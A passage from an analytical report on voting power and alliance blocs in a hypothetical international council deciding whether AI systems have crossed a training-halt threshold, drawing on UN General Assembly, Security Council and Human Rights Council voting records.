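| Probability that an ally copies its leader (c) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States refuses | 96.2% | 87.0% | 63.8% | 29.3% | 0% |
| China refuses | 96.2% | 90.9% | 79.8% | 65.1% | 53.1% |

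If Washington's allies copy its vote at least about 63 percent of the time, a well-supported finding is more likely to fail than to pass. Even if Beijing's allies always copy its vote, the finding is still more likely to pass, because Beijing's bloc has only three votes and there is a 53 percent chance that the other six states all vote yes.

Alliances this effective may look weak in a voting record. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if a leader and its followers are equally likely to vote yes, and each follower copies the leader with probability c, the correlation between two followers' votes is c². The votes of allies that copy Washington half the time have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, yet this copying cuts the finding's chances by a third.

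The calculation also assumes that each ally decides separately whether to copy Washington's vote. If the allies instead met before the vote, and half the time all agreed to follow Washington, the finding would pass with probability 48.1 percent instead of 63.8 percent. Each ally would be no more likely to copy than before, but all three would do so on the same occasions.

### Alliance or shared evidence

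Votes on a factual question should be correlated even without blocs, because the facts should influence every member. Suppose nine states each judge the evidence separately and are right nine times in ten, and half of the systems they consider have crossed the threshold. Every pair of votes then has a correlation of 0.64, and the council would adopt 99.2 percent of true findings and almost no false ones. Uncorrelated votes would be a sign that at least some of these governments were not responding to the facts.

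Now suppose the four American-side states ignore the evidence. Before each vote they agree on a common line, which is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever the truth. Each state follows the line with probability 0.8 and otherwise votes at random, so each votes with the line nine times in ten.

Their voting record would look the same as if they had judged the evidence separately. The correlation between each pair is again 0.64, and every pattern of the four votes has the same probability as before. In both cases all four refuse together 32.8 percent of the time. The difference appears only when we know whether the system had really crossed the threshold:

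| Probability that all four refuse | System has crossed | System has not crossed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges the evidence | 0.01% | 65.6% | 32.8% |
| Each tends to follow a common line | 32.8% | 32.8% | 32.8% |

States that respond to the same evidence almost never block a true finding together, while states that follow a common line block one about a third of the time. No statistic calculated from the four states' votes alone can distinguish the two cases, however long the voting record.

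The American-side votes should be correlated with the other five states' votes if everyone is responding to the same evidence, and should not be if the American side is following a private line. But allies often share intelligence that other states never see, so a correlation found only inside the alliance could come from shared secret test results as easily as from loyalty.

Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, reach a similar conclusion with an imaginary three-member Supreme Court. Justices Scalia and Thomas vote alike 90 percent of the time, while Justice Ginsburg votes independently. The votes would be exactly the same whether Thomas watches Scalia or the two share an ideology.

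Thomas may vote with Scalia because he follows him or because they share an ideology, and these explanations differ in what would happen if Scalia changed his vote. Bovens and Beisbart measure a member's influence by how much changing that member's vote would alter the chances of each result, counting any other votes that would change because of it. Scalia's influence is 0.9 if Thomas follows him and 0.5 if they share an ideology, while Thomas's is 0.5 and Ginsburg's is 0.1 in both cases. Choosing between the explanations takes information that is not in the tallies, such as who voted first or what happens when somebody deliberately changes one vote.

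Shared evidence has a danger of its own, because states that rely on the same test also share its mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this with 28 language models that cast 174,384 votes on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. In their model, if each member is right with probability a > 0.5 and the members' underlying errors have correlation ρ, a majority vote can never have an error rate below

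Φ( −Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ )

however many members vote. (Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, not a measure of power.) For the open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. With members who are right 80 percent of the time, that would leave an error rate of about 14 percent, not far below the 20 percent of a single member. Repeated votes from the same model were almost copies of one another, so a majority of three was hardly better than one. A council whose nine delegations all read one laboratory's report would have much the same problem. Separate tests by several laboratories would help more than additional delegations.

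### Being decisive and getting one's way

The example of Washington's refusal gave the probability that a finding fails, which is also the probability that Washington gets its way after voting no. That differs from the probability that Washington's vote decides the result. *Success versus decisiveness* uses an equation from the political theorist Brian Barry to connect the two ideas:

success = decisiveness + luck

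A state is successful when the result matches its vote. It is lucky when it succeeds without being decisive, meaning the result would have been the same if it had voted the other way. The figures in the next table are for any one of the nine members.

| How the council votes | Finding passes | State is decisive | State gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at even odds | 25.4% | 21.9% | 60.9% |
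| With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair | 45.1% | 13.1% | 74.1% |
| With a common leaning, equally likely to take any value | 40.0% | 11.1% | 76.7% |
| Independently, each voting yes with probability 0.9 | 99.2% | 3.3% | 89.9% |
| Always unanimously, yes half the time | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, a state's success equals one plus its decisiveness, divided by two. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all voting patterns are equally likely, though many writers have treated the two as the same quantity on different scales because of it. In the other rows, states get their way more often while their own votes matter less. Klößner and Schmidtchen find that this typically happens as positive correlation rises. In the third row, even an observer with no vote would see the result it wanted 71.8 percent of the time if it shared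 the common leaning.

Success also depends on which way a state votes. If states vote independently at even odds, a state gets its way 36.3 percent of the time when it supports a finding and 85.5 percent of the time when it opposes one. The Banzhaf measure is 0.219 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Governments that expect to oppose most findings would be content with the council's rule, even though the power index is the same for every state.

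Neither quantity reliably measures influence when votes are correlated. *Discussion topic*, a note that Bovens and Beisbart attribute to Machover and colleagues, describes five voters who decide by majority but always divide five to nothing or four to one. No single vote decides the result, yet it would be absurd to call all five voters powerless. Success can also mislead, because a member whose vote never affects the result can be as successful as a dictator by agreeing with the dictator.

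A government's power to block a finding can be measured by how much the finding's chances change when that government switches its vote. If Washington's allies judge for themselves, Washington's switch from no to yes raises the chances of passing by only 3.3 percentage points, from 96.2 to 99.5 percent. If they copy its vote half the time, the switch adds 35.9 points. If they always copy it, the switch raises the chances from zero to 99.95 percent. If one ally voted yes while Washington and its other two allies voted no, the finding would pass only if all five non-allies supported it, which has a probability of 59 percent.

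## Estimating alignment from recorded votes

The model council's positions, correlations and copying rates are only illustrations. For real governments, an analyst has to estimate them from past votes. The largest record comes from the UN General Assembly, where each of 193 members has one vote. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) covers resolutions from December 1946 to September 2025.

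The data are recorded votes, arranged in a table with a row for each resolution and a column for each state. The analyst codes the votes as numbers, measures how often each pair of states agrees, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The results are the blocs, correlations or positions used to calculate a power index.

### Coding the votes

A state can vote yes, vote no, abstain or be absent. *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) codes a no as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3. This places an abstention halfway between a no and a yes, as most researchers assume.

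The US State Department reports to Congress every year on how often other countries vote with the United States, which it calls voting coincidence. *Voting Practices in the United Nations—2005* calculated this by dividing the number of identical votes by the total number of identical and opposite votes, leaving out abstentions. China scored 13.0 percent and Colombia 8.7 percent. Since its report for 2017, the department has counted half a point when only one of the two countries abstains or when the other country is absent. China and Colombia both score 18.3 percent when the newer method is applied to the 2005 votes.

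Giving half a point for an absence can produce odd results. Afghanistan could not vote in 2024 because it owed the UN money, yet its voting coincidence with the United States was 51 percent, higher than India's 40 percent or Brazil's 36 percent. It is safer to leave absences out unless there is reason to think a state stayed away on purpose.

The best coding for abstentions depends on the body's voting rule. In the model council, an abstention works like a no, so the analyst should separate yes votes from everything else. In the Assembly, abstentions do not count towards the majority, so a reluctant government can abstain without stopping a resolution.

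### Agreement and chance

Let xᵥ and yᵥ be two states' coded votes on resolution v, and V the number of resolutions on which both voted. Their disagreement is

D = Σ |xᵥ − yᵥ| / 2V

This is 0 if they always vote alike and 1 if they always take opposite sides. Raw agreement is 1 − D. The most widely used score, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced in 1999, stretches the same quantity to run from −1 to 1:

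S = 1 − 2D

Both measures rise when states vote on resolutions that almost all of them support. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) lists seventeen consecutive resolutions, mostly on development and the environment, that went to a vote on 15 December 2025. Fifteen of them received at least 174 yes votes and at most four no votes. Two states that supported those fifteen and took opposite sides on the other two would have a raw agreement of 88 percent and an S of 0.76.

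Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, recommends two older statistics, Scott's π and Cohen's κ. They compare D with E, the disagreement that would arise if the two states voted independently:

score = 1 − D/E

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If states vote only yes or no, and the two states vote yes at rates p and q, then

for π, E = 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p and q

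for κ, E = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

S uses the same formula but fixes E at 0.5, as if every state voted yes half the time and no half the time. In the seventeen-resolution example, yes votes are so common that E is only 0.11. D is 0.12, so π is −0.06, which means the two states agree slightly less than chance would predict.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* includes every Security Council vote of that year, enough for a small calculation. The Council voted 54 times and was unanimous in 30 of them.

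| | Raw agreement, all 54 votes | Raw agreement, 24 divided votes | S | π | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 94% | 88% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| United States and Japan | 93% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| China and Russia | 89% | 75% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| United States and China | 81% | 58% | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| United States and Russia | 70% | 33% | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.17 |

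The United States and China look like partners when measured by S, but the corrected scores, π and κ, show slightly less agreement than would be expected between two unrelated states. The corrected scores also show a difference between Britain and Japan that barely appears in raw agreement. Britain abstained on two drafts that the United States vetoed, while Japan voted for both.

Häge found a similar distortion in scores based on alliance treaties instead of votes. Throughout the Cold War, S made Britain's interests look closer to China's than to America's, largely because neither Britain nor China had alliances with most of the world. With π and κ, Britain's interests looked closer to America's.

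He considers π the better choice for UN votes. A government can vote no as easily as yes, so if one state votes yes more often than another, the difference probably reflects their real positions and should lower the score. Häge and Hug later preferred κ, because how often a state votes yes also depends on which subjects come up. If one state supports 30 percent of resolutions, another supports 70 percent and they disagree on 40 percent, π is 0.20 and κ is 0.31.

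Neither statistic fully removes the effect of uncontested votes. Suppose two states each support half of twenty contested resolutions, independently of each other, and then both support eighty uncontested ones. Their π rises from 0 to 0.44, although they are no more likely to agree on a contested resolution. For a council that would vote mainly on disputed findings, it makes sense to calculate the scores from contested votes alone.

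### Ideal points and the changing agenda

Another weakness of agreement scores is that they can change when no government has changed its mind. Suppose two states disagree on ten of the twenty resolutions that the Assembly votes on every year. A war then leads to ten new resolutions, and the two states disagree on all of them. Their raw agreement drops from 50 to 33 percent.

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, deal with this by estimating an ideal point for each state over time from 1946 to 2012. They use a single dimension, which they interpret as a state's position towards the liberal order led by the United States. In an ordinal model of this kind, the support of state i for resolution v in year t is

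βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢᵥ

Here θᵢₜ is the state's ideal point, βᵥ describes how sharply the resolution divides states along the dimension, and εᵢᵥ is a random term. Each resolution has two cut-off points. A state votes no if its support is below the lower one, votes yes if it is above the upper one, and abstains if it is in between. The model estimates the states' positions and the resolutions' characteristics together, much as examiners can estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same answers.

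Resolutions repeated in almost the same words make the years comparable, because the model gives them the same characteristics each time. In the war example, both states voted as before on the repeated resolutions, so the model attributes the extra disagreement to the ten new ones, and the states' ideal points barely change. If one state had switched its vote on several repeated resolutions, its ideal point would have moved.

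The same distinction applies to claims about support for Ukraine. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) reports that yes votes for pro-Ukrainian resolutions fell from 141 just after Russia's full-scale invasion to 79 in December 2025. The later vote was on a resolution about human rights in occupied Ukraine, and the equivalent resolution a year earlier received only 81. Part of the drop therefore comes from comparing different texts, though support may well have weakened too.

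Häge and Hug object that the model assumes a single dimension, a scale that stays the same over the years, and repeated resolutions that keep the same meaning. They cite studies of the US Congress in which such assumptions almost never held. An analyst who needs only a recent snapshot doesn't have to link votes across years. The single dimension is harder to accept for threshold findings, because a state's closeness to Washington is separate from its willingness to accept a halt. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, add that both ideal points and S miss patterns involving more than two states.

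### The latest figures

The State Department's latest report covers 2024. In the General Assembly that year, voting coincidence with the United States was 89 percent for Israel, 72 percent for Germany, France and Australia, 66 percent for Japan and 32 percent for China. The average for all countries was 46 percent, above the twenty-year average of 35 percent.

That average is weak evidence about alignment. The United States voted no on 54 percent of the resolutions put to a vote, while the average member voted no on only 8 percent and yes on about 72 percent. If the average member's votes had no connection with America's, the two would still coincide about 44 percent of the time. The European allies and Japan clearly vote with the United States more often than that, and China clearly does so less often.

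The American voting record changed sharply in 2025, when the United States opposed 90 percent of the UN resolutions that passed with a vote, according to News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Focaldata, a research company, found that many countries' votes had moved away from America's and closer to China's. The number of countries strongly aligned with the United States had collapsed, while China had kept its allies, according to FlowingData's *Map of countries aligning with China* (2026).

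Erik Voeten, who maintains the ideal-point data, disputes the idea that the world moved towards China. In Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026), he writes that when two countries agree less often, votes on repeated resolutions can show which of them moved, but the fall in agreement alone cannot. The United States switched its vote on twelve repeated resolutions in 2025, compared with four in 2018 and three in 2019. In 2025, 104 countries, including its main allies, switched on none. The latest estimates place the United States far outside the range of other countries, with Israel and Argentina closest to it. Hungary and Paraguay also moved towards it, but most countries stayed roughly where they were.

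Voeten has the stronger evidence on who moved. But the distance between Washington and its allies affects the power of an American bloc whichever side moved. Knowing who moved is more useful for forecasting, because one government can reverse its own changes. The Biden administration reversed five of the seven switches from Donald Trump's first term. A smaller version of the same gap also appeared during that term. *International Political Alignment During the Trump Presidency* found that Western allies voted with the United States 7.2 percentage points less often than under earlier presidents.

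### From scores to a power index

To define blocs for the Owen value, an analyst must decide how much agreement makes two states allies. Suppose America's three allies on the model council were France, Australia and Japan. With a cut-off of 70 percent voting coincidence in 2024, Japan would not qualify, and the American bloc would have three votes instead of four. The cut-off would therefore determine whether the analyst reported a veto.

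To define a bloc, the analyst also has to compare the votes of every pair of states, because two states that each agree with Washington 72 percent of the time might agree with each other only 44 percent of the time.

Ideal points need no cut-off, because they can go straight into a Shapley–Owen index. A correlation matrix needs none either, but missing votes can make its entries inconsistent. About 89 percent of the pairwise scores that Häge and Hug examined left out some resolutions because one or both states had missed the meeting. When each of the council's 36 pairs is scored on its own set of votes, there may be no distribution over the 512 voting patterns that could produce all the correlations. Counting the patterns directly would avoid this, but the Assembly held only 95 roll calls in 2024, so most of the patterns would never occur.

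A simpler method treats the chance-corrected score as the rate at which an ally copies its leader. Suppose the ally copies the leader's vote with probability c and otherwise votes independently, and both vote yes at the same rate. They then disagree (1 − c) times as often as they would by chance, so κ and π both equal c. S equals c only if yes and no votes are equally common.

The Security Council scores show how much the choice between κ and S matters. Let the three allies be Britain, France and Japan, with copying rates equal to their 2024 κ with the United States (0.54, 0.31 and 0.31). Suppose again that Washington refuses a finding despite strong evidence, and that every state judging for itself votes yes with probability 0.9. The finding passes 74 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent if Washington votes yes, so Washington's influence is about 26 percentage points. With S in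 place of κ, the finding would pass only 20 percent of the time after an American refusal, and Washington's influence would appear to be 79 points.

These estimates are rough because the United States voted something other than yes only six times in 2024, so a few votes determine the scores. A high κ can also come from shared judgement instead of copying, in which case Washington's influence would be smaller.

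Some researchers have used real votes in power indices for existing bodies. *A Priori versus Empirical Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* (Pajala and Widgrén, 2004) compares the rescaled Banzhaf index, an a priori measure, with three empirical versions. The empirical figures, averaged over issues, were close to the a priori ones. Pajala and Widgrén conclude that the Council had no dominant ordering of governments and no lasting set of minimal winning coalitions. But individual countries' average differences from the a priori figures were still statistically significant in all three versions.

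This gives some support to using a priori indices for a body with a broad agenda, since a government isolated on farm policy may be pivotal on transport. A council that voted only on AI findings would have fewer kinds of issues to average over, so using recorded votes might change its indices more, as it did in Ono and Muto's study of the Japanese upper house.

### How well past votes predict future ones

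Most Assembly decisions leave no record of who supported them. In 2024 the Assembly adopted 247 of its 342 resolutions without a vote. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, warns that the remaining roll calls overrepresent issues on which the United States is in the minority. Häge and Hug would count each consensus decision as a yes from every member, because a state that joins a consensus has publicly accepted the result. By that method, Germany's agreement with the United States in 2024 rises from 72 to 92 percent and China's from 32 to 81 percent.

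Leaving out consensus decisions also distorts comparisons over time. Häge and Hug give a hypothetical example of two years with identical voting records, in which the United States and the Soviet Union have a disagreement score of 0.40 across ten decisions. Excluding the consensus decisions, two in one year and four in the other, raises the scores to 0.50 and 0.67. In practice, the share of resolutions put to a vote has ranged from about 10 percent to almost 50 percent. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby have compiled a more complete database of Assembly decisions. Contested votes are still the better guide to blocking, however, because no one would block a finding that everyone accepts.

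The voting rule also affects how often countries agree. In 2024, China's voting coincidence with the United States was 32 percent in the Assembly and 81 percent in the Security Council, while Japan's was 66 and 93 percent. The State Department attributes the higher Council figures to the veto, which forces members to negotiate a text that can avoid one. Raw agreement in one body therefore poorly predicts agreement in another with a different rule. Correcting for chance makes the two bodies easier to compare, because China's agreement with the United States was below the level expected by chance in both.

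Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can support one without intending to act on it, or oppose one for reasons unrelated to its content. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025) said that many American no votes rejected a "performative exercise" and not the causes themselves. Some of the recent movement in the American ideal point may therefore be a protest against the Assembly. But the lack of legal consequences also lets governments state their positions freely. In 2025, 104 countries did not switch their vote on any repeated resolution, which suggests that many of these positions are settled.

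Votes may also reflect pressure. In April 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, publicly named the ten countries that voted with the United States least often and pointed out how much of the UN's budget Americans pay (Politicsweb, *Nikki Haley names and shames South Africa for UN voting*, 2018). A bill introduced in the Senate in June 2025 is titled the *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025*.

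The evidence that votes earn aid is weak. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found in 2000 that the United States gave more aid to countries that voted with it. When Häge and Hug repeated the analysis with S and κ, the effect was statistically significant only if they used κ and counted consensus decisions. This does not rule out that threats change votes. A vote cast under pressure counts towards a block like any other, but it is harder to predict, because the United States or China would presumably push harder over a halt to its own AI industry than over a resolution on rural poverty.

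The most serious doubt is whether alignment on routine resolutions carries over to high-stakes votes. In 2024 the United States supported the Assembly's resolutions on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear plants and on human rights in Ukraine's occupied territories. On 24 February 2025 it split with its European allies over three UN resolutions on the war and, as Fortune (2025) reported, voted with Russia against one of them in the Assembly. Anyone relying on the 2024 record would have expected the allies to vote together.

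The allies did not follow Washington when they believed their own security was at risk. They might behave the same way over an AI system they considered dangerous, although American pressure could also be stronger then. Votes on AI are more relevant, but there are few of them. Until there are more, it is safer to calculate with a range of copying rates than with one estimate, because a finding's chances depend heavily on that rate.

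## How allied states have voted on AI and on disputed technical findings

The few recorded UN votes on AI are the most direct evidence of which states join the United States when it refuses to support an AI measure. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the United States voted against at least five texts on AI. Only one other state voted with it on one of these texts, and 56 did on another.

None of those texts accused a particular country of anything. A threshold finding would in effect accuse one, because it would name a system that a company in that country had built. Votes on human rights in China and on nuclear programmes in Israel and Iran are closer to a threshold finding in that respect, although they did not concern AI.

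### Recorded votes on AI

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States led and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. A Chinese-led resolution on access to AI followed in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that both passed by consensus.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a text on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The US delegation warned that the new text, which did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva, could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". A compulsory halt to training would be a much clearer case of central control, so an American government that held this view would probably oppose any threshold finding,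 whatever the evidence.

The table lists five votes in which the United States voted no. The first four took place in the full Assembly and the last in its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. The November row names only states whose positions are known from their own statements or press reports.

| | Yes–no–abstain | Voted no | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
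| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states |
| Members of the AI scientific panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | Tunisia, Ukraine |
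| AI governance draft, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | United States, EU, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay and others | Zambia and others |

The December votes did not split into an American and a Chinese bloc. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted with the United States on all three texts. China abstained on autonomous weapons and opposed none of the three. Russia and China usually agree in the Security Council, but that agreement would have been a poor basis for predicting these votes.

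Common interests explain the vote on nuclear command better than alliances do. The text called for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not. States with large AI industries might similarly oppose a halt to training even if they are otherwise rivals, but owning the technology does not determine how a government votes.

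Votes on single paragraphs show that some opponents of a text accept much of what is in it. The Assembly voted separately on fourteen paragraphs of the military AI text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that no state voted against three of them and that no more than four voted against any of the others, although five voted against the text as a whole. A council that decided on AI thresholds could likewise vote first on whether a system has the capability and then on whether to halt training. A state that accepted the evidence but feared for its industry would then find it harder to present its opposition to a halt as a technical judgement.

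The February vote was on the membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Assembly had created in 2025. The panel has forty members and publishes a yearly assessment of research on AI's risks and benefits. The Secretary-General proposed the members. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

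Only Paraguay joined the United States. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other states, including Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea and Israel, which had voted with the United States on all three December texts. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because the expert Russia had nominated had links to a Russian state bank.

Seventy-two of the Assembly's 193 members took no part in the 117-to-2 vote. Some may have stayed away to avoid choosing between the panel and the United States.

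In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee. The draft expressed support for the panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that the Assembly had created alongside the panel. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China was not a co-sponsor, and neither Kommersant nor EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports how China voted.

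Sources disagree on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47. Kommersant, Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) all give 42, but all three rely on the same Russian diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov. The higher figure is more likely because it implies that 183 states took part, in line with the 184 and 183 that EconoTimes reports for two other drafts approved at the same meeting. The full Assembly is due to take up the AI draft in December.

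### Why two states became 57

The American side grew from two states to 57 in nine months. The US position hardly changed, since it opposed the UN's role in AI governance both times, but the other governments were considering a different text by different drafters.

At the same committee meeting, only Argentina and Israel joined the United States in voting against a draft on international trade and development, which passed by 134 votes to three, with 47 abstentions. A draft on sand and dust storms received 179 votes in favour and three against. A year earlier, the committee had approved a text on digital technology with 174 votes in favour. The United Nations record lists only Argentina and the United States against it, with Israel abstaining. Using the AI vote to predict which states would side with the United States would therefore have given wrong answers for other votes that day and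 for a vote on a related subject the year before.

The 57 had different reasons for voting no. EconoTimes reports that the United States accused the drafters of favouring particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain argued that the need for a vote showed there was no consensus.

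The United States and the EU held nearly opposite positions on the substance. The United States thought the UN should not be running the panel or the dialogue. The EU had welcomed the panel in February and seems to have voted against the Russian draft partly to protect arrangements it already supported. Their identical votes in November are therefore poor evidence that European governments were following Washington. The February vote is better evidence of whether allies follow Washington, because the United States had publicly taken an unpopular position and almost none of its allies copied it.

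Russia did not accept the procedural explanations. Chumakov told Sputnik that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and development aid. According to RAPSI, he also said Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the talks, after other delegations complained of parallel negotiations, selective quotation and too much attention to open-source technology.

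American pressure does not easily explain why the same governments ignored Washington in February, unless Washington made much less effort then. Still, a government's stated reasons can differ from its real ones, and one that had given in to pressure would probably also cite procedure.

The sponsor may have mattered as much as the content. The Secretary-General made the February proposal, while the November one came from Russia, which was at war with a country that most of the 57 supported. Because the two texts also differed, the effect of the sponsor cannot be separated from that of the content. A council on AI thresholds would face the same problem if its members could propose findings. A Chinese motion against an American system, or the reverse, would encourage governments to vote based on who proposed it. If a technical secretariat proposed findings instead, allies would have one less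 reason to vote together.

The 56 states that joined the United States in November look more like a group that usually settles on a common line before voting, as EU members often do, than like states deciding separately. If each had independently had a one-half chance of copying the US vote, about 28 of them would have joined it each time. In the five AI votes, the actual number of states on the US side was 4, 5, 8, 1 and 56.

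When EU members disagree, the totals fall in between. Several nuclear disarmament texts on Reaching Critical Will's list received 35, 39 or 44 votes against in the Assembly.

The three American allies on the model council could be Britain, France and Japan, as in the earlier calculation from Security Council votes. Britain voted no with the United States on nuclear command and on the November draft. Japan voted no only on the November draft. France voted no on nuclear command, and also on the November draft if it kept to the EU's position. In that case, all three voted no with the United States in one of the five votes. If Japan was among the 44 states that abstained on nuclear command, that vote would count as a second case under the council's rule, which treats abstentions as refusals. Five votes are too few to estimate a copying rate, but they don't support the idea that these allies always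 vote together.

### The November draft under a two-thirds rule

The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, or 58 percent, because the committee needed only more yes votes than no votes. Under a two-thirds requirement, leaving abstentions out as the UN does, it would have needed 91 of those 136 votes, so the 57 opponents would have blocked it.

With 79 states in favour, 40 no votes are enough to block. The opponents had 17 more than they needed, so most of their votes, including that of the United States, were individually unnecessary. The next table shows what would have changed the result, assuming that all 27 EU members voted no.

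| | Yes | No | Share voting yes | Reaches two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 79 | 57 | 58.1% | No |
| The United States votes yes and nobody follows | 80 | 56 | 58.8% | No |
| The EU's 27 members abstain | 79 | 30 | 72.5% | Yes |
| Twelve opponents vote yes | 91 | 45 | 66.9% | Yes |
| 35 abstaining states vote yes | 114 | 57 | 66.7% | Yes |

The EU was the group that mattered most. Without its 27 votes, the United States and the other 29 non-EU opponents would have been ten votes short of blocking the draft, though the EU could not have blocked it alone either. The United States would therefore have depended on European governments that disagreed with it about the panel. Russia could have broken the block by meeting those governments' procedural objections, without changing the US vote.

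The abstentions were just as important. It is common for fifty-odd states to oppose a text in the Assembly. On 18 December 2025 it adopted four human rights texts, on sanctions and related subjects, with between 53 and 56 states voting against each, according to a table from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Switzerland opposed all four, as it did in November, and most of the other opponents were presumably the same Western states. But all four texts would also have passed under a two-thirds rule.

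| | Yes–no–abstain | Share voting yes | No votes needed to block at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | 97.1% | 84 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | 92.9% | 60 |
| AI scientific panel | 117–2–2 | 98.3% | 59 |
| Human rights and sanctions | 122–56–0 | 68.5% | 62 |
| AI governance draft | 79–57–47 | 58.1% | 40 |

(The last column holds the number of yes votes fixed. A text fails when its opponents number more than half its supporters.)

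The sanctions text and the AI draft had almost the same number of opponents, but the sanctions text would have passed with 122 states in favor, while the AI draft would have failed with only 79. The other three human rights texts would also have passed, by between three and six votes. A Western minority of this size is therefore very close to a blocking third in the Assembly. Whether it can block depends mainly on how many unaligned states turn up and vote yes.

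The unaligned states had their own reservations. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next global dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue. Supporters of a threshold finding could meet objections like Zambia's fairly cheaply, for example by paying for delegations to attend and for experts to advise them. In November, 35 more votes from abstaining states would have overcome the opposition of all 57.

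A large majority can protect a text even if abstaining states switch to voting no. In the vote on nuclear command, 69 percent of the votes would still have been in favour if all 44 abstaining states had joined the nine opponents.

These votes test only the American side's power to block. The United States has not recently put a contested AI text of its own to the Assembly, so China has had no occasion to organize opposition to one. China's record on other subjects is mixed. In December 2025, only Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia joined it in opposing a Japanese-sponsored text on nuclear disarmament. Three years earlier, many more states had sided with China when the subject was its own conduct.

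### The refusal to debate Xinjiang

In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region. It concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other Western states then asked the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, to debate the assessment at its next session, but not to endorse it.

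On 6 October the Council rejected the motion by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Passing it required a simple majority of those voting yes or no, so China could block it with as many no votes as there were yes votes. China had no veto, and it did not have Russia's vote because the Assembly had suspended Russia from the Council that April.

Most of the 18 states that voted with China were developing countries. Eight of the Council's thirteen African members voted no, and only one, Somalia, voted for the debate. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all Muslim-majority countries, also voted no, although the assessment concerned the treatment of Muslims. Many of these governments had close economic ties with China, and many also dislike UN action against individual countries, partly because they could face it themselves. The tally cannot show which motive was stronger.

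The vote was close. If two of the opponents had voted yes, the motion would have passed by 19 to 17. It would also have passed if three of the abstaining states, which included Brazil, India and Mexico, had voted yes. If China had been barred from voting on its own case, the motion would still have lost by 18 to 17.

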